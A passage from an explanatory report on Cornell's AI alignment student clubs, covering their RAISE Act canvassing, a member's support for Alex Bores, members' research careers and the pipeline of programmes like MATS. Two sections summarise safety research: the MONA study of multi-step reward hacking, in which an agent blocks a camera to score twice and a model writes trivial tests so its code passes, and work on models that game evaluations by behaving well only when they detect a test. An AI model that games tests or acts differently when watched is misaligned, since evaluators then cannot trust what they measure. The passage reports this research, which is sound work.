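No legislator or official is on record crediting the Cornell students with any effect. The students may have had little persuading to do in Ithaca itself, since both of the city's state legislators became sponsors of the bill. BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025) lists Assemblymember Anna Kelles among 48 sponsors in the Assembly, and its *NY S06953* (2025) lists Senator Lea Webb among 17 in the Senate. Webb's name is missing from the bill as printed in June, so she seems to have signed on later, but nothing connects her decision with the club.

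By the autumn, the bill had wide support. Transformer cited a poll in which 84 per cent of New Yorkers backed it, and reported that insiders thought a veto unlikely but feared that Hochul would weaken the text. More than 150 parents wrote to her asking her to leave the bill unchanged, and The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, urged her to sign it as passed. They did not persuade her, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, thanked her for bringing the law largely into line with California's.

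The students also had well-funded opponents. One industry group alone, the American Innovators Network, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. A student canvass could have mattered if it had reached an undecided legislator before the June vote, but it is unlikely to have decided the outcome because the bill already had sponsors from both parties.

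### A student's article and the Bores campaign

Bores next ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, and promised to regulate AI federally too. In June 2026 the student newspaper, the Cornell Daily Sun, published a guest article by Eric Yachbes, of the class of 2027. *Cornell, Help Send Alex Bores '13 to Congress* (Yachbes, 2026) urged other students to vote for Bores in the interest of AI safety. Few of them could probably do so, since the district is several hours' drive from Ithaca and only registered Democrats who lived there could vote in the primary.

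CAIA listed Yachbes in the notice for an end-of-semester social as the speaker for a short talk on "Constitutional AI and RLAIF", a training method in which an AI system guided by written principles gives the feedback that people would otherwise provide. But the article appeared under his own name, and there is no record of the club endorsing Bores or any other candidate. CAIA describes canvassing for the RAISE Act as a club activity, while support for Bores's candidacy was, as far as is known, Yachbes's personal view.

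Bores lost the primary on 23 June to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, with 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). A political action committee linked to OpenAI had spent about $8 million against Bores, while committees linked to Anthropic, and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent around $18 million supporting him. The former mayor Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million into a committee supporting Lasher, his former aide (Campbell and Wuthmann, *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, 2026). With Bloomberg's money included, spending on the two sides was about even.

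The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, because Lasher had been one of its sponsors in the Assembly. In his victory speech, he told the big AI companies on both sides that he wouldn't take "cues from either of you" on protecting children.

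## Members' paths into alignment work and the networks behind them

Caleb Biddulph has the best-documented career of anyone from the two groups. After leading Cornell EA, he became a software engineer on Google's Gemini models and worked part-time with a safety team at Google DeepMind. He then joined MATS, a research programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. According to Cornell AI Alignment, his mentor was Micah Carroll of OpenAI. In 2026 he was an Astra fellow working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Coleman Snell, the other former president on record, also entered the field.

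CAIA planned to give everyone at Biddulph's talk a copy of the paper from his time with DeepMind, and to discuss his newer research as well as careers in AI safety.

### MONA and reward hacking over several steps

Reward hacking is specification gaming in pursuit of a high reward. Developers usually respond by changing the reward once they spot the bad behaviour, which works only if they can recognise it as bad. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps, where an early step may look harmless.

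One of their test settings is a simple grid game in which a camera watches an agent move blocks. The agent is supposed to score with only one block, but it can obstruct the camera's view and then score twice. According to the paper's contribution statement, Biddulph designed and ran the grid experiments.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, favours the action *a* in situation *s* with the highest value of

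r(s, a) + the rewards expected later

MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgment:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Suppose each score is worth one point. Blocking the camera earns nothing immediately but makes two points possible later, so it is worth 2 under ordinary training, while the honest move is worth 1. Under MONA, those later points don't count towards the decision to block the camera. Blocking it earns only the overseer's approval, which will be very low if the overseer sees no good reason to do it. The overseer has to judge the plan without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on results, the hacking could come back.

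They also tested a language model that first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

MONA can't prevent one-step hacks, such as flattering answers, and an agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. It also rules out excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers therefore advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They intended it for future systems whose plans people can't follow.

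### Jasmine Li and models that notice a test

Cornell AI Alignment listed a Jasmine Li as a speaker at its end-of-semester social, with a short talk called "You should actually be agentic". A Jasmine Li at Cornell also co-wrote EigenBench with Lionel Levine, and a MATS fellow of the same name thanked Levine for feedback on her research. All three are very probably the same person, though no public confirmation was found. If so, two EigenBench authors, Li and Jonathn Chang, have documented ties to the club. By June 2026 the former MATS fellow was a research scientist at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, according to *HackTalk*, Apart Research's notice for an online talk.

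At MATS, Li and her mentor, Alex Turner, studied "evaluation gaming", in which a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can pass a safety evaluation and still cause harm in ordinary use. Developers can try to make their tests more realistic, but a capable model may still recognise them as tests. Li and Turner instead tried to train models to behave the same way whether or not they recognised a test.

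Their main method was synthetic-document finetuning, in which researchers have an AI system write many documents that present an idea as fact, then train a model on them as if they were ordinary text. In this case, the idea was that the model cooperates with its evaluators. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a separate study of the same technique, researchers had one Claude model think up the documents and another write about 56,000 of them. The documents totaled about 200 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the researchers mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary training text.

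The cooperation documents closed 70 to 100 per cent of the gap between tested and untested behaviour in five of seven settings. In the other two, they did about as well as a simple instruction to cooperate or a set of documents on unrelated facts. The 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper as *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*.

One setting used a model that other researchers had trained to add type hints (notes on the kind of data a program handles) only when it believed it was being tested. The model's rate of using them differed by 51.5 percentage points between the two conditions. The cooperation documents cut this gap to 6.3 points, while the unrelated documents cut it only to 40.2. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the cooperation documents reduced a gap of 5 per cent to zero, and documents encouraging the opposite attitude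 widened it to 20. The effect therefore depended on the content of the documents and not just on the extra training.

Closing the gap doesn't in itself make a model safer, because a model can close it by behaving as badly in the test as it does elsewhere. That is still useful, since evaluators then see the problem. The early experiments sorted a model's responses by whether they mentioned being tested, so a model that recognized the test without mentioning it would have been miscounted as unaware.

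It is also uncertain how deeply such training affects a model. *Shallow Beliefs* used documents that framed reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, to try to keep a model that learned to hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. This did not work, as the paper's title indicates. Li and Turner had a different aim, but the result is a reason to test whether cooperation survives further training, especially training that rewards a model for looking good.

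### The programmes around the clubs

MATS runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and some scholars continue for another 6 to 12 months in London. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors (MATS, 2025). Turner meets each scholar on his team for about 45 minutes a week and holds a weekly lunch. His former scholars have gone on to organisations including Anthropic and Redwood Research. Jiao, another member of the team, helped start and lead an AI safety group at the University of Chicago and interned at Redwood in summer 2026. The route from a student group through MATS to a research organisation is therefore not unique to Cornell.

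Cornell AI Alignment's homepage shows the logos of 12 organisations that its members "have worked with", including MATS, Google DeepMind, the policy institute RAND and METR, which tests what AI models can do. The club doesn't give names, dates or roles, so "worked with" could mean anything from a job to a short course. Harvard's club uses the same phrase above its own logos, but it also has a separate list of full-time employers and a note that a logo does not imply endorsement, both of which CAIA's homepage lacks.

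Three of the other logos belong to organisations that help students at an earlier stage. Kairos supports the people who run university AI safety groups. SPAR offers part-time, mentored research projects, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) helps undergraduate and graduate students with research, fellowships and careers. CBAI also supports the Harvard and MIT clubs, but there is no record of it supporting Cornell's.

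Places on these programmes are limited. Yixiong and Parv recall in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, their account of the student group at Georgia Tech, that SPAR quickly filled with applicants. An organiser from the University of Chicago replied that first-year students without research experience had little chance of getting in, and that clubs could give them a first project instead. CAIA's support for student research could do the same for such students at Cornell.

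Some student organisers are paid. Open Philanthropy had a fellowship for people who lead or support university groups focused on effective altruism, existential risk and related subjects. As of November 2025, it offered undergraduates in the United States $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work and proportionally less for part-time work, so a student working quarter-time on a club would get $11,250 to $20,000. Groups could also receive money for expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year. The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). It is unclear whether the fellowship still runs on these terms.

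No grant to CAIA or payment to its organisers was found. The Georgia Tech organisers, by contrast, thank Open Philanthropy for supporting their group.

The clubs share a format as well as funders and programmes. CAIA's introductory fellowship covers the same topics as Harvard's semester-long reading group. The Columbia AI Alignment Club describes itself as a community of technical and policy researchers "steering the trajectory of AI development for the better", a phrase Harvard's club also uses. The similar wording suggests that CAIA adopted an existing format, though it doesn't show who copied whom or whether the weekly readings are the same.

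Richard Ngo, later a governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote the first version of a widely used alignment course in January 2021, and student groups began running it locally. Georgia Tech's fellowship is a shortened version of a course by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. The Yale Daily News article *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms* reports that Yale's alignment club combines an eight-week fellowship with paper-reading groups and dinners. Shared courses let a new club start teaching without designing a syllabus, though students at different universities may end up with much the same picture of the field.

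### Influence and selection

In 2022, supporters of AI safety groups argued that most students had never heard of the field and that a reading course was a cheap way to reach them. Georgia Tech's effective altruism group had just run one for 33 people, about 15 of whom afterwards planned to work in AI safety. About 30 of the 33 had not been involved with the group before. However, planning to work in the field is much weaker evidence than taking a job in it, and the organisers did not report how many of the 15 already had that plan when they signed up.

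Georgia Tech's separate AI safety group has since grown large. In the 2024–25 academic year, its fellowship received over 160 applications and ran 16 groups of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimate that more than 90 per cent of the club's organisers and engaged members had taken the fellowship, but that fewer than 20 per cent of fellows became engaged members. That would be at most about 25 people from the year's 96 to 128 places.

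Georgia Tech reported in April 2026 that the group's members had published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years, and that alumni had gone to Anthropic, RAND, METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student, said research he had put together during the fellowship helped him apply to programmes such as MATS. His account is some evidence that the fellowship helped him. The list of alumni is weaker evidence of the group's influence, because it doesn't show where they would have gone without it.

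Students who already care about AI safety are the most likely to join a club, so comparing members with other students can overstate the club's effect. At a hypothetical university of 1,000 students, 20 are already set on the field, and half of those 20, but nobody else, will get jobs in it whether or not there is a club. If 16 of the 20 join a club along with 24 curious students, 8 of its 40 members, or 20 per cent, will become researchers. Only 2 of the other 960 students will, or about 0.2 per cent. Members would be nearly a hundred times as likely as other students to become researchers without the club having changed anyone's career.

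A fairer test would compare students who got a place with similar applicants who didn't. If a club with too many applicants chose among them by lottery, any later difference in careers would probably be due to the fellowship. Georgia Tech had more applications than places, but its organisers don't report using a lottery or following up those who missed out.

They report that fewer than 5 per cent of the new undergraduates who volunteer for their research programme have had no exposure to technical research, which suggests strong selection. The Chicago organiser estimated that a first project could bring a beginner about a year closer to a job in AI safety, on a path that usually takes three years or more. If so, a club could be useful even to students who would have entered the field anyway.

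A former president of Columbia's effective altruism group worried that such groups had too much influence, and the wrong kind. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he describes going to a conference and a retreat in California three months after he became involved. He knew little about the ideas being discussed, heard almost everyone call AI safety the most important cause, and went home believing it. He later concluded that social pressure was much of the reason he believed it, and that a retreat left no time to look for counterarguments.

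As an organiser, he then favoured students who reached the same conclusion. At the end of one introductory course, two of his five students chose AI safety as the most pressing problem, although neither had a background in AI. He urged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but did not follow up with the three who had chosen climate change or global health. He also thought organisers were paid far too much, and proposed paying only those who needed the money.

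Cornell students appear briefly in his account. He hosted a retreat for newcomers from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the University of Pennsylvania, and felt afterwards that he had failed because he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously. This suggests that newcomers could resist whatever pressure they faced. He concedes that he probably overestimates the influence of discussion leaders, since the people who stay tend to have had similar views already. That concession weakens both his complaint about persuasion and any claim that the groups create AI safety researchers.

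An early commenter agreed that the social pressure was real, and observed that a group can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought carefully for themselves. The same commenter suggested that AI safety should become a separate movement, leaving effective altruism free to consider many causes. Another objected that people who had reached AI safety through the principles of effective altruism should not have to leave effective altruism. Cornell has separate clubs for the two, but there is no evidence that this exchange influenced that arrangement. Nor is there any public complaint of such pressure at Cornell.

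It is hard to tell from these careers whether the Cornell groups led members into alignment work or attracted people already headed there. Biddulph was Cornell EA's founding president, so the group can't have first interested him in effective altruism, though running it may have strengthened his commitment or introduced him to useful people. ML Anthology, an index of research papers, lists the EigenBench author as Jasmine Xinze Li and credits her with an earlier alignment paper, ProgressGym, from 2024. She was therefore publishing in the field before the first CAIA event with a known date, in October 2025.

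Jinzhou Wu is the only person on record who took CAIA's introductory fellowship and went on to lead one of its meetings. CAIA described Wu at the time as researching AI alignment. Wu's case is the best evidence that the fellowship leads to further involvement, but Wu was still a student, and it is unknown whether the research began before or after the fellowship. Cornell students can also get into alignment without CAIA. At Math+AI @ Cornell, for example, Levine helped mentor a spring 2026 project that used EigenBench to design a public ranking of models by their values.
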